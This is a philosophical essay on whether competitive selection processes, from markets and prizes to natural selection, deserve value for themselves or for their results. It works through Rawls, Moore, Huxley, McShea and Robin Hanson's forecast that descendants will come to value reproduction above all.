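# Should we value selection processes or what they select?

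## What is a selection process, and in what ways can someone value it?

A selection process is any process in which variants differ in how well they persist, spread or get chosen, so that some come to replace others. Natural selection is the most familiar example, but markets, elections, examinations, literary prizes and the slow replacement of one custom by another also qualify. People value such processes for different reasons. One person likes markets for the goods they deliver, while another values free competition regardless of who wins. These two rarely disagree when the results are good, but they do when a process selects something bad. Anyone who would welcome a long-term future decided by competition has to choose between these views. The debate over that choice relies on a few distinctions from biology, economics and political philosophy.

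### Variation, success and retention

The most general definition of selection comes from the population geneticist George Price. Price (1995), in *The Nature of Selection*, matches each member of a population before some change with whatever survives of it or descends from it afterward. Selection in relation to a property has occurred if the amount each member leaves behind is non-randomly related to how much of the property it had. Price deliberately kept preferences and decisions out of the definition, so it covers both a frost and a panel of judges. The definition excludes pure chance, and Price notes that a shopper who had paid for "selected eggs" would object on learning that they had been selected at random.

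For the simple case in which members pass on their property unchanged, Price's mathematics comes down to one line:

$$\Delta \bar{x} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, x)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here *x* is the property, *w* is the number of survivors or descendants a member leaves, and a bar marks an average. The average of *x* changes by the covariance between *x* and *w*, divided by the average of *w*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells one of Darwin's examples, in which wolves with long legs run faster, catch more prey, and so leave more long-legged young. Suppose two wolves have legs 60 centimetres long and leave one cub each, two others have legs 70 centimetres long and leave three cubs each, and every cub has exactly its parent's leg length. The covariance is 5 and the average number of cubs is 2, so average leg length should rise by 2.5 centimetres. The eight cubs' legs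 do average 67.5 centimetres, up from 65 among the parents.

So the wolves vary in a trait, the trait affects how many cubs they leave, and the cubs inherit it. The biologist Richard Lewontin stated much the same three conditions in 1970, but a population can sometimes evolve without meeting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two variants that leave equally many offspring, with one breeding twice as fast as the other. Such cases matter for the exact scope of Darwin's theory but rather little for arguments about value.

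Bickhard and Campbell, in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, argue that the same pattern of explanation applies well beyond biology. In a market, the variants are firms with different products and habits of work. Firms that make a profit stay in business and carry their routines forward, while those that keep making losses disappear. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, stressed that a firm can survive by making a profit without aiming at profit or understanding why it makes one. The firm also doesn't have to be good in any absolute sense. Alchian compares the market to a race in which the fastest runner wins even if every runner loafs.

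An election is a simpler selection process. The variants are the candidates, voters prefer some to others, and the law keeps the winner in office until the next vote. New candidates aren't copies of past winners, though parties may imitate whatever won last time.

Competition, in the ordinary sense, is a struggle over something that one party can have only at another's expense. It often drives selection, as it does in all three examples, but selection can happen without it. A hard winter that kills the thin-coated animals in a herd selects for thick coats even if food is plentiful and no animal takes anything from another.

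### The selection criterion and the observer's standard

The selection criterion is the property that determines which variants win, whether or not anyone intended it or values it. It can be hard to identify from the results. Price imagines a prospector in a district where gold and silver occur in the same ore. Only the gold is recognisable by its colour, so the prospector picks samples by the look of the gold and comes home with a good deal of silver too. Both metals are more concentrated in the bag than in the hillside, and each would covary positively with selection, though only gold was the criterion. Someone who saw only the bag could easily think the prospector had selected for silver, and would then be surprised by the results from the next valley, where the two metals do not occur together.

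Criteria also differ between selection processes, even ones that look alike. In *Form vs. substance in selection through competition*, Wagner and Yazigi (2014) argue that elections and markets are both competitive but need not favour the same qualities in the people who succeed at them, just as a champion diver need not be a champion swimmer.

A selection criterion is a fact about the process, and it may not match the standard an observer uses to judge the result. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, argue that selection as such does not imply improvement. If a wolverine kills the slowest reindeer in a herd, the herd's average speed goes up. But it would also be selection if the wolverine killed the swiftest, or if a dictator shut down a country's most efficient firms. The economist Friedrich Hayek, one of the market's warmest defenders, concedes a similar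 gap in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), a translation of a 1968 lecture. He says the market does not in general ensure that the ends most people think more important come before the less important ones. Goods succeed in a market when they can be sold at a profit, so an observer who judges by urgency of need will often find the result wanting.

Someone who says that a process has selected badly means that its outcome does poorly by some standard, and they need to say which one. The process itself may have run without error.

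### Four attitudes to a prize

Imagine a city that awards an annual poetry prize. Anyone can enter, five judges read the poems without the authors' names, and the poem with the highest total score wins. The selection criterion is whatever earns high scores from these judges. Four people are fond of the prize.

A publisher values the prize as a means. It gets poems written and gives the public a reason to buy them, and if a system of grants did this better for the same money, she would switch to grants without regret. Philosophers say the prize has instrumental value for her, meaning that she values it for what it brings about. Dull winning poems count against the prize in proportion to how often the panel picks them.

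A retired poet who entered the contest eleven times and never won values it for itself. He thinks it is good that strangers submit their work to the same test under the same rules. He would still think so after a year that produced nothing worth printing, though he would be disappointed as a reader. For him the contest has final value, which is the value a thing has for its own sake. Whether a fair procedure can have that kind of value is a question for later.

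A bookseller uses the prize as a guide, without having a view on whether it is a good thing. She cannot read two hundred poems, but five competent people have, so the winner is probably worth a place in the window. She is treating the verdict as evidence of quality, which presupposes that quality is something apart from the verdict. If she reads the winning poem and finds it dull, she has to weigh her own judgement against the panel's, and may end up thinking less of either.

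The prize's secretary holds the oddest view of the four. He thinks the panel makes a poem the best of the year by picking it, and that anyone who calls the winner dull is confused. The only complaint he will consider is that somebody broke the rules.

The bookseller and the secretary both defer to the panel, so in an ordinary year no one can tell their views apart. But a close reading of the poem can change the bookseller's mind and not the secretary's. Much confusion about markets and evolution comes from sliding from the bookseller's position, "it survived, so it probably has some merit", to the secretary's, "it survived, so it is good".

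Hayek gives the best argument for the bookseller's attitude. He says it would be absurd to hold a sporting event, an examination or a competition for poems if the organisers already knew who would win. People use competition to discover facts that would otherwise stay hidden. He concedes that if the facts weren't known in advance, nobody can check how well competition has uncovered them. We can observe only that societies which rely on competition do better at such discovery than societies which do not, and Hayek thinks history strongly supports this. His argument supports competition in general, but it does little to show how far to trust a particular verdict.

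Luck further weakens particular verdicts. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses his lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen would still be playing after a thousand years. An onlooker might think these families were remarkably gifted. Alchian concludes that a firm's survival for a century proves nothing about its merits until we know how many firms started out and what risks they took. The bookseller has more to go on than the onlooker, because she knows that the judges read the poems, but she should still ask how close the scores were.

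A person can hold several of these attitudes at once, and the usual defence of competitive institutions combines them. In *Putting yourself on the line*, Drissen and Engelen (2024) concede that competitions for jobs, grants and university places lead to beneficial outcomes and that they can be a fair way of selecting people. These merits are separate, since a grant competition might stop producing beneficial outcomes when reviewers change what they reward, yet still be fair.

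### Rawls on fair procedures and fair results

The philosopher John Rawls supplied the standard tools for deciding when a view like the secretary's is correct. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he distinguished three relations between a procedure and the justice of its result.

Two people want to divide a cake, and the fair division is half each. If one cuts and the other chooses, the cutter does best by cutting evenly, and each gets at least half by their own estimate. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice because the standard for the right result does not depend on the procedure, and the procedure is sure to meet it.

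A criminal trial also has an independent standard, since the court ought to convict the defendant if and only if the defendant is guilty. But no rules for evidence and juries achieve this every time, which makes the trial an example of imperfect procedural justice. A court can follow the law exactly and still convict an innocent person.

Gambling is a different case, called pure procedural justice. Suppose several people freely make a series of fair bets, nobody cheats, and one of them ends up with most of the money. No standard apart from the bets makes some other distribution the right one, so whatever distribution the bets produce is fair. This holds only if the players actually make the bets. A thief who takes the same sum from the same people cannot justify it by saying he might have won it from them at cards.

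The secretary has a strong case about who is entitled to the prize money, because the rules give it to whoever the panel picked. But he is wrong about which poem is best, unless a poem's quality is nothing more than the panel's scores, which hardly any reader of poetry believes. The same prize can therefore involve pure procedural justice in awarding the money, as in gambling, and an imperfect procedure in judging the poems, as in a trial.

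The gambling case supports only limited conclusions, for two reasons. First, fair bets make the resulting distribution fair, but fairness is only one respect in which a result can be good. A loser may have gambled away the rent, which harms his children even if the dealer was honest. The second reason goes back to Price and the eggs. In a game of pure chance, no property of the players decides who wins, so there is no selection criterion, and nobody can complain that the game favoured the wrong sort of person. Markets and elections do favour some properties over others, so people can make that complaint about them. Rawls wanted to extend pure procedural justice well beyond gambling, to the shares of income that people end up with in a society whose basic institutions are just. His extension depends heavily on that condition, and a defender of an actual selection process would have to show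 that something like it holds.

### Judging before and after the result

Someone can also judge a process before or after its result is known. An *ex ante* judgement is based on all the results the process might produce and how likely each one is, while an *ex post* judgement is based on the result it did produce.

The publisher might have to choose between two panels. From experience, she expects the panel of critics to pick a good poem in eight years out of ten and the panel of local dignitaries to do so in five. She chooses the critics, expecting two bad picks in ten years, and they pick a bad poem in their first year. She can regret that pick and stand by her choice of panel without contradicting herself, because she regrets one result of a method she still endorses.

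Alchian found the same structure in business decisions. An action taken under uncertainty has a spread of possible outcomes, only one of which will happen. A firm can say afterward which available action would have earned the most, but when the spreads overlap, it can't use "choose the action that will earn the most" as a guide beforehand. It can only choose the spread it prefers. Hayek applies this idea to whole economies. A good discovery procedure improves the prospects of people whom nobody can name beforehand, without promising any of them a particular result. Competition can do good only if some expectations are disappointed, so a competitor's disappointment doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong with the arrangement.

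A process is still open to criticism under this distinction. If the critics choose badly five years running, the publisher should start to doubt that eight in ten was the right estimate and revise her *ex ante* judgement. She also has another prize to award next year, which may bring a better result. When a selection process runs only once and nobody can undo its outcome, someone can still endorse the process and regret the result, but no later rounds can produce better results.

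## What dilemma is put to people who welcome a competitive future?

A competitive future is a long-term future in which competition and selection, and not collective choice, mainly settle who the inhabitants are and what they value. Some people would welcome it. A critic can ask them what they like about it, and the two obvious answers, that competition brings good results and that competition is good in itself, both lead to trouble. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

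1. Anyone who welcomes a competitive future values competition either for its results or for itself.
2. Competition can produce a bad result.
3. Someone who values competition for its results has no reason to support it where its results are bad.
4. Someone who values competition for itself has to accept whatever wins, however bad.
5. So anyone who welcomes a competitive future must either withdraw the welcome where the results are bad or accept bad results.

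The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to reject it has to reject one of them. Premise 2 is hard to deny because it requires only that a bad result be possible, though some people try to by redefining "bad". Premise 1 leaves out people who value competition for both reasons. Premise 3 does not distinguish between judging before the result and judging after it. A supporter who judges before the result will accept some bad results, as the publisher did when her panel of critics chose badly in its first year, and will withdraw support only when the expected results turn bad.

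Premise 4 relies on an ambiguity in the word "accept". The retired poet who loves the poetry prize for its own sake accepts that a dull poem won, in the sense that he doesn't want the judges to take the money back. He can still think the poem is dull and the year a poor one. The critic needs him to accept that the year went well, all things considered. He has to accept that only if he values nothing but the contest, or if the contest outweighs everything else he values.

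### Rodents across the galaxy, people on Earth

You can test whether a person values only winning by describing a victory they would hate. In "Which Of Your Origins Are You?", a post on his blog *Overcoming Bias*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he was inclined to see his core as an attempt to win at natural selection, for reasons covered in the next section. A reader tried this test on him in a comment that offered him two futures.

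In future A, all of Hanson's descendants have become small, mouse-like rodents without sapience, through either evolution or engineering. An alien race likes them, carries them around the galaxy on its spaceships, and keeps them from dying out for millions of years. In future B, his descendants are sapient and also last for millions of years, but there are far fewer of them, and the aliens confine them to Earth. The rodents in A do much better at natural selection than the people in B, yet the reader expected Hanson to prefer B.

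Someone who prefers B cannot hold that only the number of their descendants matters. Their preference also sets a minimum weight for sapience. If A contains a trillion rodents and B contains ten billion people, someone who prefers B and scores each future by adding up the value of its descendants must value one person more than a hundred rodents. The reader concluded that anyone who accepts this must also say which traits they want in their descendants, and whether sapience is enough or honesty and kindness matter too.

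But preferring B doesn't show that reproduction has no value for the person who chooses it. They may care about both the size and the character of their line, and B's better character may make up for its smaller size. A different case would test whether descent counts at all. Suppose that every sapient descendant will die out whatever happens, and that the aliens have room for one species of rodent. They can take either the person's own remote descendants or an unrelated species that is exactly like them. Someone who would rather the aliens took their own descendants gives descent some weight, even if they chose B.

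The case also has less to do with competition than it seems, because neither future contains an open contest. The rodents in A flourish because an alien race is fond of them, so A selects for charm, and the people in B are stuck on Earth because the same aliens keep them there. A person who admires rivalry under common rules could dislike both futures and choose B without giving up that view. The case is a problem for someone who measures success by counting descendants. Even that person can avoid contradiction by choosing A, and the reader had no argument against that choice except the expectation that hardly anyone would make it.

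### Changing one thing at a time

The rodent case changes the number of descendants, their minds and their freedom all at once. A cleaner method varies the result first and then the process, holding the other fixed each time.

Suppose many ways of life compete for a thousand years under rules that everyone can live with. In one version the winners are curious and gentle, and in another they are cruel, but the rules, the number of rivals and how close the contest is are the same in both. Anyone who prefers the gentle winners cares about results. Now suppose the gentle way of life prevails in both versions, but in one it wins the contest and in the other a small council imposes it at the start and bans the rest. Someone who is convinced that the two worlds end up alike and still prefers one of them cares about the process.

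In *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, the philosopher G. E. Moore (1903) used comparisons of this kind against Herbert Spencer, the Victorian writer who tried to base ethics on evolution. Spencer claimed that pleasure is the ultimate aim, and that more evolved conduct is better so long as it produces more life and life contains more pleasure than pain. Moore pointed out that a small quantity of intensely pleasant life could contain more pleasure than the greatest possible quantity of life only just worth living. If pleasure is the only good, the smaller quantity is better, even though the conduct that leads to it is less evolved. And if Spencer would prefer the larger of two quantities of life when both contain the same pleasure, he must value quantity of life for its own sake, despite his claim that pleasure is the ultimate aim.

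It is hard to keep the result fixed when comparing the two processes, because people who live through a thousand years of rivalry have different lives from people under a council, and those lives are part of what each process brings about. The comparison therefore has to stipulate that the lives along the way were equally good, which is hard to imagine. Philosophers also disagree about what can belong to a result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on properties it has apart from its relations to anything else, while philosophers such as A. C. Ewing let some relations count. On Moore's view, the gentle world is equally good in itself whether its people won a contest or a council installed them, and any difference lies in what came before. On Ewing's view, having won fairly could make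 the final state itself better. People who agree that the process matters may therefore disagree about where its value lies. For the dilemma, the simplest approach is to describe the outcome without its history and evaluate the process separately.

Scoring them separately gives four combinations, which are easiest to see in elections:

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Good process | An open election brings in a capable government | An open election brings in a cruel government |
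| Bad process | A rigged election brings in a capable government | A rigged election brings in a cruel government |

Someone who cares only about results ranks the two capable governments equally, and likewise the two cruel ones. Someone who cares only about the process ranks both open elections equally and above both rigged ones. Someone who cares about both puts the open election of a capable government first and the rigged election of a cruel one last, but caring about both doesn't settle how to rank the open election of a cruel government against the rigged election of a capable one. The dilemma is about fair contests with bad winners, and supporters who have only considered contests that turned out well may not know what they think of such cases.

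### Defining "good" as "selected"

The prize's secretary, who thinks the panel makes a poem the best by picking it, would reject premise 2. Someone can reason the same way about the future and define "good" as "selected". Competition then cannot produce a bad result, so the dilemma disappears.

Moore gave the best-known argument against definitions of this sort, called the open-question argument, in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, an earlier chapter of *Principia Ethica*. He argued that whatever definition of "good" anyone offers, people can still meaningfully ask whether the thing so defined is good. Suppose a custom has spread across a continent and displaced all its rivals. If "good" meant "selected", asking whether the custom was good would be the same as asking whether it had been selected, and nobody who knew the history would bother to ask. But people who know the history do ask whether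 the custom is good, and they understand one another. So "good" and "selected" express different notions.

One objection to Moore's open question argument is that it assumes its conclusion, because anyone who defines "good" as "what wins" will deny that the question is open. Moore's defenders answer that "what wins is good" looks like a real claim that someone could dispute, unlike "a bachelor is an unmarried man". A more influential objection, dating from the 1970s, accepts that the notions differ but denies that the properties do. "Water" and "H2O" express different notions, yet chemists discovered that water is H2O, and perhaps goodness could likewise turn out to be some natural property. The usual answer is that "water" picks out whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers, so chemists could discover what that is, while "good" leaves nothing of that kind to discover.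 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is nothing like a consensus on the argument's merits.

The critic of a competitive future can accept that "good" means whatever wins. Saying that a competitive future will be good then means only that it will contain whatever wins, which everyone already knew and which gives nobody a reason to look forward to it. The critic can then ask, without using the word "good", whether the supporter would be glad to see cruelty win. If the supporter says no, they face the same dilemma in different words.

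A more careful supporter claims only that whatever wins is in fact always good, not that "good" means "whatever wins". Moore's argument doesn't refute this claim, just as it doesn't refute someone who thinks that pleasure is the only good thing but doesn't think that "good" means "pleasant". But the claim must still hold up against examples, and the biologist T. H. Huxley had already supplied some in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, natural selection would work as usual, but the fittest plants might be lichens, diatoms and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. Huxley blamed the confusion on the word "fittest", which suggests "best" even though the theory does nothing to justify that meaning. In an 1890 letter reproduced in *Jungle versus Garden*, he had written that selection may work towards degradation, and gave external parasites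 as his example.

Huxley's second argument was aimed at people who look to evolution for moral guidance. Evolution may explain how people came to have moral sentiments, but it explains immoral ones equally well. The thief and the murderer, he said, follow nature just as much as the philanthropist. Explaining where both kinds of impulse came from gives no reason to prefer either. He concluded that moral progress in society depends on combating the "cosmic process", his name for the struggle for existence in nature, and replacing it with one that favours the ethically best.

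The critic and historian Leslie Stephen, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, replied within months that morality develops the cosmic process rather than fighting it. Species depend on one another as well as competing. If the wolves ate all the sheep and the sheep ate all the grass, all three would be gone. A bird that deserts her nest avoids many dangers, but a species whose birds all did so would not last a generation. Stephen thought human sympathy grew out of instincts like the one that keeps a bird on her nest. He may well be right, and if so, selection produces admirable conduct more often than Huxley's talk of combat suggests. Bad results would then be rarer but still possible, and premise 2 requires only that they be possible. Stephen himself thought that only experience could settle whether evil predominates over good.

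Oliver Curry (2006), in *Who's Afraid of the Naturalistic Fallacy?*, defends a more modest link between evolution and ethics. He follows David Hume in treating moral values as projections of human desires that aim at the common good, and he uses evolutionary biology to explain why people have such desires. This does not support defining "good" as "selected". On a view like Curry's, the standard for what is good comes from these desires, so a future that frustrated them would be bad however successfully its inhabitants spread.

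### Does evolution come with its own standard of success?

Some people resist this by comparing evolution to a sport. The rules of tennis make winning the aim, so nobody needs an outside standard to say who succeeded. Perhaps survival and reproduction are the aim of evolution in the same way. In *Evolutionary Success*, the biologist Daniel McShea (2023) finds three problems with this comparison.

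McShea suspects that people who write "success" want the approval that comes with the word, since a writer who wanted only to describe what happened could call it a trend. He also describes a species that expands by using resources recklessly and destroying its rivals, leaving its environment poorer and less diverse. Many people would feel uneasy about calling that species successful, because of values that have nothing to do with the process that favoured it. There is also more to success than winning, even in tennis. Roger Federer's admirers praise his manners too, and Venus Williams inspired people to take up the game whether or not she was winning.

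Evolution likewise promotes more than fitness. McShea argues that diversity and complexity tend to increase even without selection, because accidents accumulate and make individuals and their parts differ. He lists more than a dozen properties that biologists have said rise over the history of life, including body size, intelligence and ecological dominance, but researchers have documented the trend quantitatively across all life and all of its history for only three of them. The direction can also depend on which trait is measured and in which animals. The maximum number of cell types has risen across animals as a whole, while the number of skull bones has fallen in vertebrates. A lineage might do well by one measure and badly by another, and there is no agreed way to combine them. So a person who promises to value whatever evolution promotes still has to choose which measure to use, and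 evolution provides no basis for that choice.

It is also doubtful that a process has aims. On *Minds Almost Meeting*, her podcast with Hanson, the philosopher Agnes Callard compares selection to a hill. Over time, rounder and smoother objects roll to the bottom, and some objects become rounder after a long time on the slope. The hill's shape explains where the objects end up, but it would be odd to say that the hill was trying to shape them. McShea accepts talk of what nature "values" as long as the word stays in quotation marks. He adds that even if nature had real values, they would have no authority over ours, so if we learned that nature valued complexity, we could still value simplicity.

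### Supporting competition while it works

A supporter of competition can also accept premise 3 and see no problem with it. They would say that they back competition because they expect it to turn out well, and that they would stop if they expected otherwise. This is the publisher's attitude to the poetry prize. It is consistent, and it answers the dilemma by giving up any claim that competition deserves support regardless of results.

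The supporter then needs a standard for good results that doesn't mention winning. Moore showed this by listing three ways to connect evolution with ethics without committing a fallacy. First, a person may hold that evolution has in fact been progress. They then have to work out which of its changes were improvements, since a process that has done good overall may still have done harm in many cases. Second, they may hold that being more evolved is a sign of being better, though not the same thing, which also requires them to know what "better" is. Third, they may use evolution only to learn what people can achieve and how, in which case they need other grounds for deciding what to aim at.

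Like the bookseller, a person can have a standard and still need help finding what meets it. A supporter with a clear idea of a good life could reasonably expect competition to produce ways of living it that no planner would have thought of. Moore was therefore too quick to think that someone who had already settled what was good would hardly need evolution as a guide to getting it.

They also need evidence that the selection criterion will keep matching their standard. A good record helps only if conditions stay similar. Moore stressed that the development of higher forms of life was a temporary historical process that depended on particular circumstances as well as on natural laws. The same laws would produce the reverse in other circumstances. In Huxley's example, a change in temperature could be enough to make lichens the fittest, and a long-term future may bring much larger changes.

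Withdrawing support may also achieve nothing. The publisher has another prize to award next year, but people in a competitive future who decide that things have gone wrong may be unable to do anything about it. Conditional support makes practical sense only if somebody can still intervene, and the supporter has to say who that is and when they should act. Someone who wants competition to settle everything can't allow for such intervention.

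### Valuing both, at a price

The remaining escape rejects premise 1. A person can value competition for itself and for its results, and trade one against the other. A simple version scores a future as

$$V = R + kP$$

where *R* is the value of the result, *P* is 1 for an open contest and 0 for a rigged one, and *k* is the rate of exchange, or how much result the person would give up for an open contest. Let a good result score 10 and a bad one −10. An open contest with a bad winner then scores *k* − 10, and a rigged contest with a good winner scores 10.

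If *k* is 5, the person counts a bad winner as bad overall even after an open contest, so this part of the dilemma doesn't trouble them. If *k* is 15, they count that future as good overall but still prefer the good winner from the rigged contest. They prefer the open contest with the bad winner only if *k* is above 20. But results can be much worse than −10. Someone with a higher *k* accepts worse results, but for any finite *k* some result is bad enough to outweigh it, and at that point they withdraw their support much as the publisher does.

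On Moore's reconstruction, Spencer held that more life is better than less, but only if life contains a surplus of pleasure. Someone could value competition in the same way, as good whenever its results are at least tolerable and worth nothing otherwise. They would then not have to celebrate a competition with a monstrous winner. But they would have to explain why a tiny worsening of the result, from just tolerable to just intolerable, removes all of the process's value.

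McShea would seem to object to any such trade. He holds that nature's standard and the human standard are incommensurate, meaning that nothing connects them that could settle a conflict between them, even in principle, and that a theory resting on both is incoherent. This is a good objection to someone who claims nature's authority for competition and their own authority for kindness, but it doesn't apply to someone who cares about both fair contests and kind people, because both concerns rest on a single human standard. McShea himself describes a conflict within the human standard, between using resources efficiently and giving human potential free rein. He thinks people may not know themselves well enough to say what mixture they want, but he treats this as a difficulty in applying the standard rather than a flaw in it.

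A person could work out how much they value an open contest relative to its outcome by imagining worse and worse winners until they would rather somebody had rigged it. To persuade anyone else, they would need to explain what makes an open contest valuable and whether it keeps that value when something terrible wins.

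## Why do some people side with selection over their own values?

Most people, if they imagined worse and worse winners, would presumably reach one they could not accept. A few writers seem willing to go on accepting them. Robin Hanson is inclined to see himself as, at his core, trying to win at natural selection, and the British philosopher Nick Land sides with the growth of intelligence against anything people now care about. Unlike the retired poet, who loves contests, they side with selection because they think that it will probably decide the future anyway and that our present values have no good claim against it.

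Some people who side with selection confuse predicting that it will replace human values with endorsing that outcome. The two need separate support. A doctor can predict that a tumour will grow without wanting it to. Similarly, someone who expects selection to replace human values needs more than that forecast to decide whether to dread, resist or welcome it.

### Descendants who simply want descendants

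In his 2021 blog post *On Evolved Values*, Hanson starts from the familiar claim that evolution selects, roughly, for creatures that do whatever leads to more descendants in the long run. In creatures with brains, selection also shapes the brain's habits. Economists often describe a decision-maker as having beliefs about what will happen and values that rank the possible results, and as using both to choose the option with the best expected result. Hanson says that to the extent an evolved brain fits this description, it should act much as if it had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants relative to its rivals, but only in the environments where it evolved.

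Human beings want sugar, sex, respect and the company of their children, rather than simply wanting descendants. Hanson calls this a "big mess of opaque habits and desires", and these can misfire when conditions change. A taste for sugar led people to ripe fruit when fruit was scarce, but it can lead to diabetes where sugar is easy to get. Someone who wanted only descendants, and knew it, could work out what to eat in either situation. Hanson expects this simpler, more abstract value to do better in varied and changing environments. He therefore predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will probably know directly that they value having more descendants. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

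He thinks the forecast holds under almost any form of society, as long as selection can operate. If mobs punish anyone who breaks their norms, selection will favour people who please mobs. If a democratic world government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour people who gain influence over that government. Pleasing the mob or the government is then a means of having descendants. The forecast is the same whether the descendants are biological or artificial, and whether or not whole communities reproduce as units.

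Hanson measures evolutionary success by the whole package of physical and cultural traits, and he thinks no part can do well for long if the package does badly. Suppose someone is making the colour purple more popular. They may feel that they are winning an evolutionary contest, since something of theirs is spreading. But if the habits that lead them to promote purple also hold back their other traits, people with those habits will become rarer, and purple will lose its promoters.

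Hanson's forecast has no date, and its claim that a mess of desires will give way to a single abstract one is a conjecture. Hunger is quick and nobody can talk a person out of it, whereas a creature that worked out every meal from first principles would make mistakes and waste time. Hanson may still be right about the very long run.

Hanson admits that a person can decide not to care about winning and use what they have to serve their current values. But they must then accept that tendencies like theirs will make up a shrinking share of future behaviour. People who leave even one per cent fewer descendants than their rivals in each generation would fall from half the population to less than one per cent of it in 500 generations. Someone who builds a useful bridge at the expense of their own line leaves behind a bridge but fewer people inclined to build bridges, and Hanson asks whether civilisation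 is really better off with more such acts today and fewer later. Sometimes it clearly is. If someone gave up having children to work on eradicating smallpox, the world gained more than it lost, because the disease stays gone whether or not later generations share their temperament.

A deeper problem with Hanson's warning about lost influence is that most people want influence because of what they would do with it. Someone who wants the future to be kind has a reason to want plenty of kind people in it. But Hanson forecasts that the way to stay numerous is to have descendants who value having descendants and are kind only when that helps them have more. A kind person who did this would gain a large share in a future that lacked the kindness they wanted to promote. The warning may convince them that kindness will be hard to preserve, but it gives them no reason to stop caring about it.

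Hanson sees only one way out, which is to stop evolution or slow it drastically. That would take a strong government over the whole civilisation, it would last only until the civilisation met expanding aliens, and he thinks it would risk gradual decay. He concludes that it isn't worth these drawbacks. Here he moves from forecasting to taking a side, because someone who cared more about keeping present values could accept the same drawbacks. In an addition to the post, he concedes that there may be many possible equilibria, including some in which maximising reproduction also serves other values, but he doubts that anyone could maintain such an arrangement for long.

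### Identifying with the process

Hanson gives a more personal reason for siding with selection in *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*. He begins by arguing that culture, temperament and experience give people values detailed enough for the world they live in, but not for very different worlds, such as a galaxy full of rodents. He thinks someone choosing between random possible worlds would hardly know what to do and would mostly react to surface features. He doesn't think philosophers and futurists do much better when they project the values of their own time and place onto such worlds.

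Hanson's remedy is for people to treat their past choices and intuitions as data, look for a simple pattern, and discount whatever doesn't fit. Similarly, a scientist who fits a curve to scattered measurements doesn't draw it through every point, because some of the scatter is error. It helps to know what produced the data, and Hanson says human values were produced by natural selection working on both genes and culture.

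The person then has to decide which of these influences to embrace and which to dismiss as noise. At one extreme, they embrace everything, including the accidents of mood and wording that tipped some past choice. At the other, they take winning at selection as their core value and treat the rest of their character as the best strategy selection has produced so far, which they will drop if it turns out not to work. Most people are somewhere in between. A woman who notices that she trusts tall men more than short ones may count that as an error, but she won't say the same of her love for her brother, even though selection may well have shaped both. Hanson can find no principled way to draw this line. He finds it hard to accept embracing everything, so he feels pushed towards the other extreme, though he grants that this might feel awkward.

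Several of his readers were not persuaded. One objected that even if natural selection shaped our values, this gives us no reason to value winning at it, because winning isn't what our values are about. Suppose a father learns that the hospital swapped two babies and that the boy he has raised for ten years carries none of his genes. Selection helps explain why fathers love the children they raise, since in the past those children were usually their own. But the father doesn't conclude that he loved the boy by mistake. Genes help explain his love, but they aren't what he loves, and learning the explanation gives him no reason to start loving them.

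The same reader preferred what moral philosophers call reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until they fit together. For example, someone might start from the badness of their own suffering and come to think that suffering is bad no matter who undergoes it. The reply was that reflection alone doesn't settle which accidents of history to embrace. But reflection doesn't have to sort values by their causes. The woman who distrusts short men can see that height has nothing to do with honesty, and drop her distrust, without knowing where it came from. Reflection will leave some hard cases, and two careful people may reach different conclusions. That doesn't justify going to an extreme, just as the lack of a sharp border between short and tall men doesn't justify calling all men tall.

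Hanson's preferred extreme also leaves it unclear what counts as winning. Genes and culture both evolve, and they can favor different behavior. A priest who keeps a vow of celibacy may win thousands of converts and leave no children, and it isn't obvious whether he has won or lost. Another reader asked which level of selection counts. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson mentions unsettled questions about how to weight different long-term descendants, and about whether to worry more about a risk that would hit all of them at once. He calls these details, and for a forecaster they are, since selection will settle them in time. But a person choosing a core value has to settle them now, and "try to win" is too vague a goal to settle them.

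### What can contingent values claim?

Hanson's critics must also explain why they should be loyal to their own values, since they admit that people with a different history would have had different ones. A villager in 1600 who was sure that witches should burn could equally have defended his values on the grounds that they were his.

One reader replied to Hanson that their own values were a contingent product of biology, time and place, and that they would still apply them unchanged to the far future, even knowing that they would have other values if they lived there. The reader thought that unless moral facts exist independently of anyone's mind, there is nothing to discover, and the decision is like deciding whether to eat a piece of cake. This position is consistent, and it also means that nobody can call Hanson's choice of selection a mistake.

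A better answer is that everyone judges by values they already have. History produced the wish to win at selection just as it produced the wish to be kind, so the contingency of our values is no reason to prefer winning to kindness. The villager's case for burning witches depended on false beliefs about them. People can be loyal to their values and still expect to correct them, so long as the corrections come from learning or reflection, and not merely from, say, the villager's neighbours having more children than he did.

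Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) gives the best-known argument from the evolutionary origins of values. It argues against realism about value, the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. Street argued that natural selection has had an enormous influence on those attitudes. For example, people tend to think they have more reason to help their own children than to help strangers, and ancestors with that tendency would have left more descendants. A realist has to say how selection relates to the independent truths. If there is no relation, it would be a coincidence if our values were right, like reaching Bermuda in a boat left to the wind and tides. If the realist says that selection favoured ancestors who could detect the truths, that is a scientific claim, and Street thinks there is a better explanation.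 Judging that they ought to look after their children leads people to do so, which helps them reproduce whether or not the judgement is true.

In one realist reply, David Enoch suggested in 2010 that if survival is at least somewhat good, selection would push people towards many true beliefs about value without anyone having to detect the truths. The worry is that Enoch assumes one truth about value to defend our knowledge of the others.

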